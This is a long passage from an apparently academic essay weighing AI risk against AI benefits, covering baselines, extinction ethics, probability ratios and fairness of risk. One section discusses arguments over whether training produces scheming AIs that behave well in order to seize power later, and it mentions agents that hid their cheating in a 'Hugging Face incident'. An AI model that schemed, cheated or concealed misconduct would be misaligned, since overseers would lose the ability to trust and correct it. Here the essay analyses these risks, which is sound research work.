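The two groups had the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by saying that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and avoid risks when thinking about gains but accept them when thinking about losses.

The two best-known comparisons in the AI debate each set a different reference point. Häggström's taxi passengers are safe until the driver suggests jumping the gap, so the jump offers a small gain at a terrible risk. Bostrom's heart patient is already dying, so refusing the operation looks like accepting a certain loss. Tversky and Kahneman's findings suggest that people would be more cautious after hearing about the taxi and more willing to gamble after hearing about the patient, whatever they think the probabilities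 are.

Expected value does not depend on the baseline if people keep to the same one. Suppose, as in Bostrom's simplest model, that people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. Measured from the 40 years, launching is worth

0.9 × 1,360 − 0.1 × 40 = 1,220 years

and holding back is worth nothing. Measured from the 1,400 years, launching brings an expected loss of 140 years and holding back a certain loss of 1,360. The difference is again 1,220. But an advocate who credits AI with the extra years and also charges caution with the deaths from delay has counted the same lives twice, and arrives at a difference of 2,580 years.

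Choosing a baseline also means predicting what would happen without AI. In Jones's second model, consumption without AI keeps growing at 2% a year, but the death rate stays at 1% for ever. His baseline therefore includes ordinary economic progress but not ordinary medical progress. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk under his formula is 29%, in return for fast growth and half the mortality. That limit falls to 18.5% if other research would have lowered the death rate to 0.75% anyway, and to 4.3% if other research would have halved the death rate.

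The same question arises about harms. Benthall points out that a virus able to kill everyone would be dangerous however people designed it, and that if such a virus is possible, someone might invent it a little later without AI. AI would then be responsible only for bringing the danger forward. He concludes that public health deserves much of the attention that now goes to AI. His point about viruses is reasonable, although a few years' delay could help a lot if people used it to prepare. It does not apply to an AI that takes control for its own purposes, because that danger would not exist without AI.

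Some people think the choice of baseline matters morally. In their view, it is worse to take a year of life from someone than to fail to give someone an extra year, so they can consistently treat forgone cures as less serious than deaths caused by AI. But a patient whose government bans a working drug has a stronger complaint than one whose drug nobody has invented. A pause in AI development lies somewhere between the two, because it would stop people from looking for cures that might not exist.

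### A tenth of humanity, or a tenth of a chance

A catastrophe that is certain to kill 10% of people, or 800 million, has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Jones's models treat the two as equally bad because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way.

Whether that is right depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process of everyone dying, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. People with what Torres calls an equivalence view think nothing else about extinction is bad, while those with a further-loss view think the absence of humans afterwards is also bad.

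Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that human extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the death of everyone ends all the good that people might still have achieved. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, thinks the deaths of the final 1% differ from the rest only in degree.

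The distinction is easiest to see if humanity faces either risk ten times. Under the certain losses, about 35% of the original population survives, and these people can have children and rebuild. Under the gamble, there is a 35% chance that everyone survives and a 65% chance that nobody does. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, but later generations are certain only in the first, and the two views disagree about whether that matters.

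A further loss can be put into Jones's terms. If the end of humanity is as bad as F additional deaths, a 10% chance of it costs

800 million + 0.1 × F

expected deaths, while the certain death of a tenth of humanity still costs 800 million. With an F of only eight billion, the gamble is twice as bad. With Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, it is more than a million times as bad. So Jones's assumption is harmless to someone who cares only about people alive now, and a drastic one to someone who cares about future generations even moderately.

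If a tenth of humanity dies, there are nine survivors for each victim, and many of them will spend years in grief and poverty, whereas extinction leaves nobody to grieve. An equivalence view could therefore rank the certain loss of a tenth of humanity as slightly worse than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which many people will see as a good reason to doubt the view.

### If AIs flourish afterwards

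Some utilitarians argue that human extinction would be less bad if AIs caused it than if an asteroid did, because the AIs might go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid might leave nothing that could think or feel. If AIs can have well-being, and well-being matters equally whoever has it, the future would still contain a great deal of value. Every generation dies and leaves the world to another, so on this argument, a person who sees the end of humanity as the loss of the whole future is expressing a preference for one species.

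Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, considers such reasoning dangerous in itself. He distinguishes "hx-risk", the risk to humans, from the broader "x-risk", because someone could try to protect the future from existential catastrophe while accepting the loss of humanity. He quotes the Turing Award winner Rich Sutton, who said it would be OK for AI to cause human extinction if people were really holding the universe back. He also reports a guess, rather than a survey result, from the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. It is easier to accept Hendrycks's more modest worry that people who want a cosmos full of happy AIs may take risks with human lives that the public would refuse.

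Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, gives more weight to the well-being of those with whom a person is more closely connected, as parents do with their children. This explains why humans might put humanity first without assuming that AIs count for nothing. One difficulty is that people also feel more connected to others of their own nation or race, a feeling they should resist according to most moral theories. Hendrycks also relies heavily on most people finding the utilitarian conclusion repellent. Their reaction is some evidence against the conclusion, but it doesn't show which step in the argument is wrong.

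The utilitarian argument depends on the AIs that take over being conscious and having good lives, and nobody knows how likely that is. Torres's distinction also limits the argument. Flourishing successors could make up for some or all of the further loss from humanity's absence, but they wouldn't help the eight billion people who died early and against their will. Torres notes that even most people who think humanity's disappearance would be good condemn bringing it about in that way.

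The dispute matters less to the everyday case than it first appears, because the break-even probability of 1 in 18,600 a year counts only the deaths of living Americans, not the loss of future generations. Believing that AIs would have wonderful lives afterwards therefore gives no reason to raise it.

### A consistent comparison

Most of these mistakes come from treating the two sides of the comparison differently. A fair comparison should therefore have:

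- **The same baseline.** Gains and losses both start from one description of what would happen without the new system.
- **The same time span.** A yearly benefit belongs beside a yearly risk, and a one-off risk beside all the benefits it buys.
- **The same population.** If the deaths are worldwide, so are the benefits.
- **The same level of detail.** A vivid account of one side makes it seem likelier, as the survey question about losing control suggests.
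- **No double counting.** A death from delay cannot be both a cost of caution and a benefit of AI.

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) imagines a salesman with a "Cursed Microwave". It cooks food perfectly, paralyses the whole family so they can never work again, and has a "2 to 25 percent chance" of destroying the human race.

The range of 2% to 25% combines estimates of two different outcomes. Sam Altman once gave an interviewer the 2% figure for human extinction. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. If it also includes mass unemployment, the salesman counts that harm twice, because the paralysis already stands for losing one's livelihood. Neither figure has a time frame, while the microwave cooks dinner every day. The salesman also compares a benefit to one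 household with the death of everyone. He leaves out medicine, although Smith goes on to say that the hope of a vastly longer life is one reason people build AI.

A more careful version would keep only the 2% figure, treat it as a one-off risk of extinction and count Americans on both sides. At $10 million a life, today's everyday benefits from AI would have to continue for almost 380 years to offset that risk. So Smith is right to turn down the machine if all it does is cook. But if it also lengthens lives, the answer changes. In Bostrom's simple model, about ten extra months of life per person would justify a 2% risk.

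## What ratios of harms to goods can and cannot show

People like to reduce a long, careful comparison of AI's harms and benefits to a single ratio. A pessimist may count nine ways for AI to go wrong and one for it to go well. Someone else may judge that a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, and an economist may divide a system's benefits by its costs. None of these ratios is a probability of harm, although people often treat them as one. Each can still help with a decision when combined with the right information.

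### Nine bad futures and one good one

Suppose the pessimist's bad futures include an engineered plague, an accidental war, a permanent dictatorship and six others, while in the one good future AI cures diseases and people stay in charge. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of harm is 90%. Without any new evidence about AI, the pessimist could merge the nine bad futures into one, "AI goes badly". Treating the two remaining futures as equally likely makes the chance of harm 50%. An optimist could instead keep the nine bad futures separate and split the good one into 91 versions, according to which disease AI cures first, which brings the chance of harm down to 9%.

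All these calculations use the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give two possibilities the same probability if they are equally ignorant about both. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) dates the rule to the mathematician Laplace, while the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, traces it to a 1678 memorandum by Leibniz.

The rule sometimes works very well. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines that are two needle-lengths apart. If every position and angle is equally likely, the needle should cross a line with a probability of 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times, and van Fraassen reports that the results match the prediction very closely.

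The same rule gives conflicting answers for a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes should have edges shorter than 1 cm. Those cubes also have faces smaller than 1 cm². If all face areas up to the maximum of 4 cm² are equally likely, only a quarter of the cubes should be that small. If all volumes up to the maximum of 8 cm³ are equally likely, only an eighth should be. *Typical Worlds* (2019) concludes more generally that the results depend on how people divide up the possibilities, and that the division they find natural often depends on what they happen to be interested in.

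Michael Huemer defends a narrower version of the rule, which applies only to the variable that explains the others. If the factory's machines cut each cube to a chosen edge length, then length explains volume, and a half is the right answer. This version gives little support for treating the futures on a list as equally likely. Futures result from how companies train AI systems and how people use them, and nobody has a list of equally likely possibilities for those causes.

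People who know very little also don't have to treat every possibility as equally likely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. That person might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, but they know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for a star, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star.

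An expert who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 25% might have plenty of evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards extinction and the rest pointing away. Or the expert might have 0.1% of the relevant evidence for extinction, 0.3% against it, and no idea about the other 99.6%. The ratio is one to three in both cases. Lohn therefore wants officials to ask experts to rate the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against one. Lohn accepts that the answers would still be guesses, but officials could see how much the experts don't know.

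### Counting an AI's possible goals

Researchers have argued most about counting an AI's possible goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, such as getting gold coins or the reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now would help it survive training and pursue that goal later. So far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, and if training picked one at random, it would almost certainly produce a schemer.

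Carlsmith doubts this strict version of the argument. He compares it to claiming that nobody can build a car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he will eat. Even 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal might not matter much. If each step of training at least halved the remaining possibilities, a hundred steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million.

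He gives more weight to a vaguer argument, that many different goals would lead to scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have good reason to think that training avoids it. In 2023 he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. Real networks learn to add, but counting implies that they would memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

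Bad solutions are also within reach of training. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. These networks were usually close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. So training does not pick at random from everything that fits the data.

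Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody cannot justify so low a figure, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad does not show that scheming is unlikely. That requires separate evidence, and they offer some but discuss it only briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape.

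The researcher who blogs as TurnTrout criticises the same counting arguments and worries that people lobbying in Washington have based some of their policy proposals on unsound reasoning.

### Counts with weights

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger objected that their parody counts each possible set of answers once, although many different programs can give the same answers.

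Suppose a program has to fill a file of exactly one million bits. A table of memorised answers takes up 500,000 bits, so the other 500,000 can be anything. A rule for addition takes up only 1,000 bits and leaves 999,000 free. So 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ files contain the table and 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ contain the rule. Based on these counts, we should expect the network to learn the rule, as networks do.

In mathematics, a measure assigns a weight to each set of cases. Counting is the simplest measure because it gives every case the same weight. A ratio of cases is good evidence when there is good reason to accept the measure. Most lottery tickets lose, and the organisers designed the draw to give every ticket the same chance, so any particular ticket will probably lose. A list of nine bad futures could also be useful evidence if somebody could justify a 1% probability for each. If no two could happen together, the chance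 of harm from them would be 9%.

Hubinger's reply answers the objection to counting, but it does not show that AIs will scheme. If simpler programs get more weight, someone still has to show that a schemer is simpler than an honest model. One commenter argued that it is, because an honest model has to specify helpfulness, while a schemer's goal could be any random bits that happened to be in the right place. The commenter also accepted that deception takes more computation, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its false story.

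Another participant asked what counting adds once the weights determine the result. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The participant also described an AI that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes. A vast number of other wrong goals would also have fitted the new examples, but the AI learned none of them.

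The argument started again in May 2026 with a LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, which considered all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those animals would have legs, yet a great many of the clever animals that evolved do. A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but granted that counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how companies actually train AI. This position seems more reasonable than either extreme.

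Researchers who want to use a count of goals therefore need to learn how training selects among them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents this view. According to the paper, many goals fit the same training rewards, and which one the AI learns depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another when both fit the data. Among the conditions for deceptive AI, the paper presents the development of harmful long-term goals in training as the least certain.

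Researchers can learn from observed behaviour and use what they learn without counting any goals. For example, if the agents in the Hugging Face incident hid their cheating because training had rewarded undetected cheating, researchers have learned how one kind of deception arises.

Counting past events is safer than counting imagined ones, but it still requires choosing which events to count. Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 from reference classes, groups of comparable cases such as the effects of human intelligence. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He concluded that the risk is too high to be a case of Pascal's mugging, and that most of the comparisons do not suggest that extinction is more likely than not.

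### A hundred to one

Another kind of ratio compares how bad a catastrophe would be with how good success would be. Suppose someone assigns a utility of −1,000 to a catastrophe, 0 to doing without the new AI system, and 10 to success. The catastrophe then looks a hundred times as bad as success is good. If we add 500 to every number, the new numbers describe the person's preferences just as accurately, but the catastrophe is now at −500 and success at 510, so the hundred-to-one ratio is gone.

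| | Original utilities | With 500 added |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −1,000 | −500 |
| No new system | 0 | 500 |
| Success | 10 | 510 |
| Loss if the system causes a catastrophe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain if it succeeds | 10 | 10 |

Temperature works in a similar way. Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* explains that zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that neither zero means there is no temperature. So 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio changes when the two figures are converted to 68°F and 50°F.

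The zero point on a utility scale is arbitrary because of how decision theorists obtain the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how much better she thinks Cardiff is, someone offers her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery for a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale.

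Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent the same preferences as utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Cardiff's utility is a third higher than Bangkok's on the first scale and a quarter higher on the second, so neither figure describes the preferences themselves. Bangkok is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales.

In general, if u is a person's utility function, then so is

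a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, accordingly denies that the zero point is a "real" fact about a person's values.

Moving the zero makes no difference to a decision because it changes the expected value of every option by the same amount. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, releasing the system has an expected value of

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2

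compared with 0 for doing without it. After adding 500 to each utility, release is worth 489.8 and doing without it is worth 500. Release is worse by 10.2 in both cases.

Ratios of differences between utilities, however, are the same in both columns of the table. Measured from the situation without the system, a catastrophe would lower utility by 100 times as much as success would raise it. The break-even formula should use these differences, which give 10/(10 + 1,000), or 1 in 101. Someone who mistakenly used the utilities 510 and −500 would get 510/(510 + 500), and would accept a risk of just over 50%. "A hundred times as bad" is therefore meaningful only when the speaker also gives the baseline.

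Even a correct ratio of stakes does not show how likely the catastrophe is. A bet that wins $10 or loses $1,000 is terrible if a coin flip decides it, but good if the player loses only by rolling five sixes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 7,776. Jones's choice between using a powerful AI for 40 years and stopping at once likewise depended on whether the yearly risk was 1% or 2%, although what people stood to gain or lose stayed the same. To use a ratio of stakes, a decision-maker needs an estimate of the risk, or at least good reason to place it above or below the break-even figure.

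A ratio that compares losses and gains to different people needs a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people could have identical preferences about three cities, although one sees them as ranging from a living hell to a dream come true and the other merely from bad to quite bad. Their choices would not show that one has more at stake. To claim that a catastrophe would harm one person a hundred times as much as AI benefits another requires a common unit, such as money or years of life. Dollars and years have a natural zero, so one amount can be twice another, but a dollar or a year may matter much more to one person than to another.

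### Benefits divided by costs

A benefit–cost ratio is total benefits divided by total costs. Officials use it to judge whether public projects give good value. The result can depend on whether a harm is added to the costs or subtracted from the benefits, even though the calculation looks more objective than counting scenarios or assigning utilities.

Suppose an AI system would bring $100 million in benefits, cause $20 million in expected harm and cost $10 million to run. An analyst who counts the harm as a cost divides 100 by 30 and gets a ratio of 3.3. Another, who subtracts the harm from the benefits, divides 80 by 10 and gets 8. The ratios differ only because the analysts classify the harm differently, and both find a net gain of $70 million.

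| Project | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Ratio | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, with harm as a cost | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 70 |
| AI system, with harm as a reduced benefit | 80 | 10 | 8 | 70 |
| Flood barrier | 60 | 15 | 4 | 45 |

The barrier ranks above the AI system if the analyst counts harm as a cost, but below it if the analyst subtracts harm from the benefits. A company seeking approval could therefore raise its system's ranking without making the system safer. Ranking by net gain avoids this problem because it puts the AI system first either way.

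Ratios are still useful when something is in short supply. Suppose the city has $30 million to spend and could buy several of either project with the same results each time. Three AI systems would bring a net gain of $210 million, and two barriers would bring $90 million. The right ratio for this choice is net gain divided by spending alone, because harm does not use up the budget. If the city wanted to limit harm instead of spending, it should use the gain per unit of harm, and the barrier would come first because it does no harm in this example. An analyst therefore needs to know what is limited before deciding where harm belongs in the ratio.

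The British government has become warier of these ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* examined the official guidance on judging public spending and rejected arbitrary thresholds. The Treasury does not automatically consider a ratio below one poor value, or allocate money simply by ranking projects with different aims by their ratios. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the change and complains that the ratio had come to dominate decisions about public investment.

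A project with a ratio below one may still be worthwhile because some of its benefits have no price. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) asks officials to describe the costs and benefits they cannot express in money, including who receives them and how uncertain they are. With AI, the more worrying omission is a cost. An analyst who cannot put a price on existential catastrophe may leave it out, and the system in the example would then have a ratio of 10.

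Even when an analyst includes the harm, the ratio does not show the probability and size of the loss behind it, so a reader who sees only "3.3" cannot tell how small a change in the probability would reverse the conclusion. An expected harm of $20 million could be a certain loss of $20 million or a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $20 billion. If the true chance of the larger loss were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $200 million and the system would not be worth having.

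### Ruling an option out

Adding harm to spending or subtracting it from benefits can give ratios of different sizes, but both will be above one or both below it. If the benefits are 100, dividing 100 by the sum of harm and spending gives less than one exactly when 100 minus the harm is less than the spending. So an analyst who has counted everything important, and stated the probabilities and the baseline, can use the ratio to reject an option, even if its exact size is not a good basis for ranking.

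With the earlier figures for American users and a value of $10 million per life, a 1% yearly risk of extinction gives generative AI a ratio of goods to harms of about 0.005. No reasonable correction to the survey of users could raise that to 1, so anyone who accepts the 1% has to reject the trade or revise one of the other figures.

At a yearly risk of one in a million, the ratio is about 54, which also looks decisive. It is 10,000 times higher than the other ratio only because the assumed probability is 10,000 times lower. Anyone who uses either ratio to persuade others has to defend the probability behind it.

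### How much evidence to demand

Large stakes cannot make a catastrophe more likely, but they can be a good reason to demand more evidence of safety. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should require much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

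Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Because such a reaction would have been so terrible, they had reason to keep checking their calculations long after they would have accepted a result about something less important, even though its severity did not make it more likely.

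The ratio of harm to benefit determines how sure a company should be that a system is safe before releasing it. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and success would bring 10 units of benefit, the company should release the system only if it is more than 1,000/1,010, or about 99%, sure that the system is safe. If a failure would do only 10 units of harm, being just over 50% sure would be enough.

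A larger potential harm can require much more testing. Suppose developers could rehearse a release as often as they liked without endangering anyone. To be 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe was below 1 in 101, they would need about 300 rehearsals in a row without one. If the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, they would need about 300,000. Real developers cannot rehearse a global catastrophe, and an AI may behave differently in a test, so they would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works.

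In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. His reply is especially convincing for AI, where experts are unsure about the probabilities. But Jeffrey's division of labour is useful, because an expert who quietly raises an estimate to be on the safe side makes the risk harder for others to weigh. Officials who then add their own margin of safety would count the same stakes twice.

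Inductive risk also applies to the mistake of rejecting a safe system. If the benefit of success rises from 10 to 1,000 while the harm from a catastrophe stays at 1,000, the required confidence in the system's safety falls from 99% to 50%. A company that offers only nicer pictures should therefore have to provide much stronger evidence of safety than one with a cure for a common fatal disease, if the possible catastrophe is the same. This gives Häggström a better reason to put the burden of proof on developers than a general preference for safety, at least when the benefits are small. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions also reduce people's freedom, and that this loss belongs among the harms of wrongly rejecting a system. They would then have to estimate how large it is compared with the possible loss of life.

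## When it is fair to expose everyone to the risk

Suppose a vaccine spares everyone in a country of 50 million people a week of flu, but kills about one person in a million. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is equivalent to losing $10, and most people would pay more than that to avoid a week in bed. The benefits outweigh the deaths by this measure, but about 50 people will die so that the others can avoid the flu, and their families could still ask whether the programme was fair.

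Whether it is fair to expose everyone to a risk depends partly on when the risk is judged. The vaccine is good for everyone ex ante, meaning that it improves each person's prospects beforehand. An ex post judgment is based on what happens to people afterwards, when a few have died and the rest have gained a week.

### A million children

In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but would permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. The risks are independent, so about 1,000 children would die if the government chose the second vaccine.

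In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) works through the choice for one child, Ann. If full health has a utility of 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would therefore choose it. The same is true of every other child, so the government could tell each family afterwards that it had done what was best for their child. Frick thinks this justifies the choice to each person without adding together different people's benefits.

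Someone who judges ex post compares the strongest complaints that people will have once the results are known. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so on this view the government should choose the first vaccine and leave a million children disabled. Scanlon's contractualism originally worked this way, but he later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

Rüger thinks he should not have. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain will shoot either into the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying debris will slightly disfigure each hostage and lower their utility from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. But if the boxes are opaque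 and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected utility of 9.62 if the ordinary box is shot and 9.52 if the others are. Frick's view then favours letting the person in the ordinary box die.

Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make this acceptable. The number of hostages also matters, which ought to worry Frick. With 20 hostages instead of 26, the same calculation would save the person in the ordinary box. So the view lets enough small injuries outweigh a death after all, provided nobody knows who will die.

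Judging ex post has a more practical problem. Almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people take part, and the person who dies has a stronger complaint than someone whose delivery is late. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the contractualist principles that actually avoid aggregation would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. That seems sensible, although it leaves open how much weight each should get.

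### When everyone lives or nobody does

The risk of extinction differs from the vaccine's risk because the risks to different people are not independent. If all eight billion people took a vaccine with a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 would die, and at least one death would be practically certain. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives each person the same risk and has the same expected number of deaths, but the chance that anyone dies is only one in a million.

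This removes much of the disagreement between the two approaches. Rüger suggests that people who judge ex post should consider how likely it is that anyone will end up with a given complaint. Someone will almost certainly die from the vaccine and so have a complaint against it, but the chance that anyone will have such a complaint against the AI is only one in a million, the same as each person's risk beforehand. The AI also doesn't sacrifice a few people for the comfort of the rest, because it would kill either everyone or no one.

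The AI therefore looks easier to justify than the vaccine, which many people will find backwards. One explanation is that contractualism leaves out the loss of every later generation, because no living person can make that complaint. Sharing a risk equally is fairer to the people who face it, but it doesn't make the risk smaller or wiser to take.

Comparing prospects one person at a time can also give badly wrong answers when someone will die without help. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, because none of the others has nearly as strong a claim, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20 on average,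 and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and needs to be supplemented with other moral principles.

Suppose an AI system would certainly cure one dying patient but had a 1% chance of killing everyone else. The patient's claim is about a hundred times as strong as any other person's, so a view that only compared individual prospects would favour releasing the system, even though the expected death toll is 80 million. Frick would presumably appeal to his other principles at far lower levels of risk, but then the decision would depend on those principles rather than on fairness to each person.

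### A system that works for each person

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that some risky activities cannot be split into identical individual gambles, the way Frick splits his vaccination example, because people don't all face the same odds. With everyday AI, everyone faces the same odds of death, but the gambles still aren't identical because the benefits differ, with one billion people using ChatGPT and seven billion not using it.

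The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test in 2003 that accounts for such differences. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is a fairly good example. Drivers endanger each other, but each gets to travel, and people who never drive still get ambulances and groceries.

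Ordinary cost–benefit analysis lets one person's large gain make up for another's loss, but Hansson's test does not. If a system has to benefit every person it endangers, the limit on acceptable risk is the lowest individual break-even probability rather than the average, and that probability is zero for anyone who gets nothing from AI.

A defender of AI can answer that people who never open a chatbot may still benefit from cheaper services or a doctor with less paperwork. Companies or governments could also pay them for bearing the risk. If a life is valued at the usual figure of about $10 million, a yearly risk of one in a million calls for paying each person $10 a year. That comes to $3.4 billion a year for the whole United States, which AI's benefits could easily cover. At a yearly risk of 1%, each person would have to be paid $100,000 a year, which no AI company could afford.

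BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) lists conditions for letting frontline workers take risks for others. The benefits should outweigh the downsides, the workers should be volunteers or get extra pay on fair terms, anyone harmed should be compensated where possible, and everyone should take special care to reduce the danger. With extinction, volunteers cannot bear the risk in other people's place, and nobody could pay compensation afterwards. The remaining conditions are payment in advance, benefits that outweigh the downsides, and special care to reduce the danger.

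Children are a harder case because they have more years to lose than adults do, and other people decide for them. They may also gain more from medical progress, but they can wait for it more safely. A ten-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so delaying a cure for old age by a decade would do that child very little harm.

For gravely ill people, the same decade could mean certain death. Suppose advanced AI would give everyone 20 extra years if it succeeded and kill everyone if it failed. If every year of life counts equally, the break-even risk of failure for a patient with a year left is 20/21, or about 95%. For a child with 70 years left, it is 20/90, or about 22%. Both could benefit from a launch at a 10% risk, but a launch at a 50% risk would help the patient and harm the child.

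Poor people may also have more to gain from growth, as Jones's model implies. But whether a system passes the test depends on what they would actually receive. If the new wealth and medicine stayed in rich countries, a system that put poor people at risk would fail.

The result of Hansson's test depends largely on what counts as the "system". Hardly anybody loses from modern technology as a whole, so almost any new device could pass as part of it. Few would pass if people had to justify each one separately. A standard between these two seems right, since a fair system of give and take cannot include a risk that could end the whole system merely because the other risks were worthwhile. On that reading, the test is a strong objection to risking extinction for everyday goods. It is a less decisive objection to taking that risk for medicine, at least if everyone could expect to get the treatment.

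### Asking eight billion people

If people agreed to the risk, it might not matter so much that some gained more than others. In medicine, a patient who understands an operation can refuse it. Giving everyone on Earth the same right would stop almost every project, because even one objector in a million would mean 8,000 vetoes. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have prevented the technological progress that made people much richer. But he quotes Hansson's 2006 view that a weaker procedure is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

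Häggström therefore calls for collective consent instead, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough about it to judge. He thinks this is necessary even if no catastrophe happens, because the companies' plans would still transform the labour market and the rest of society. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

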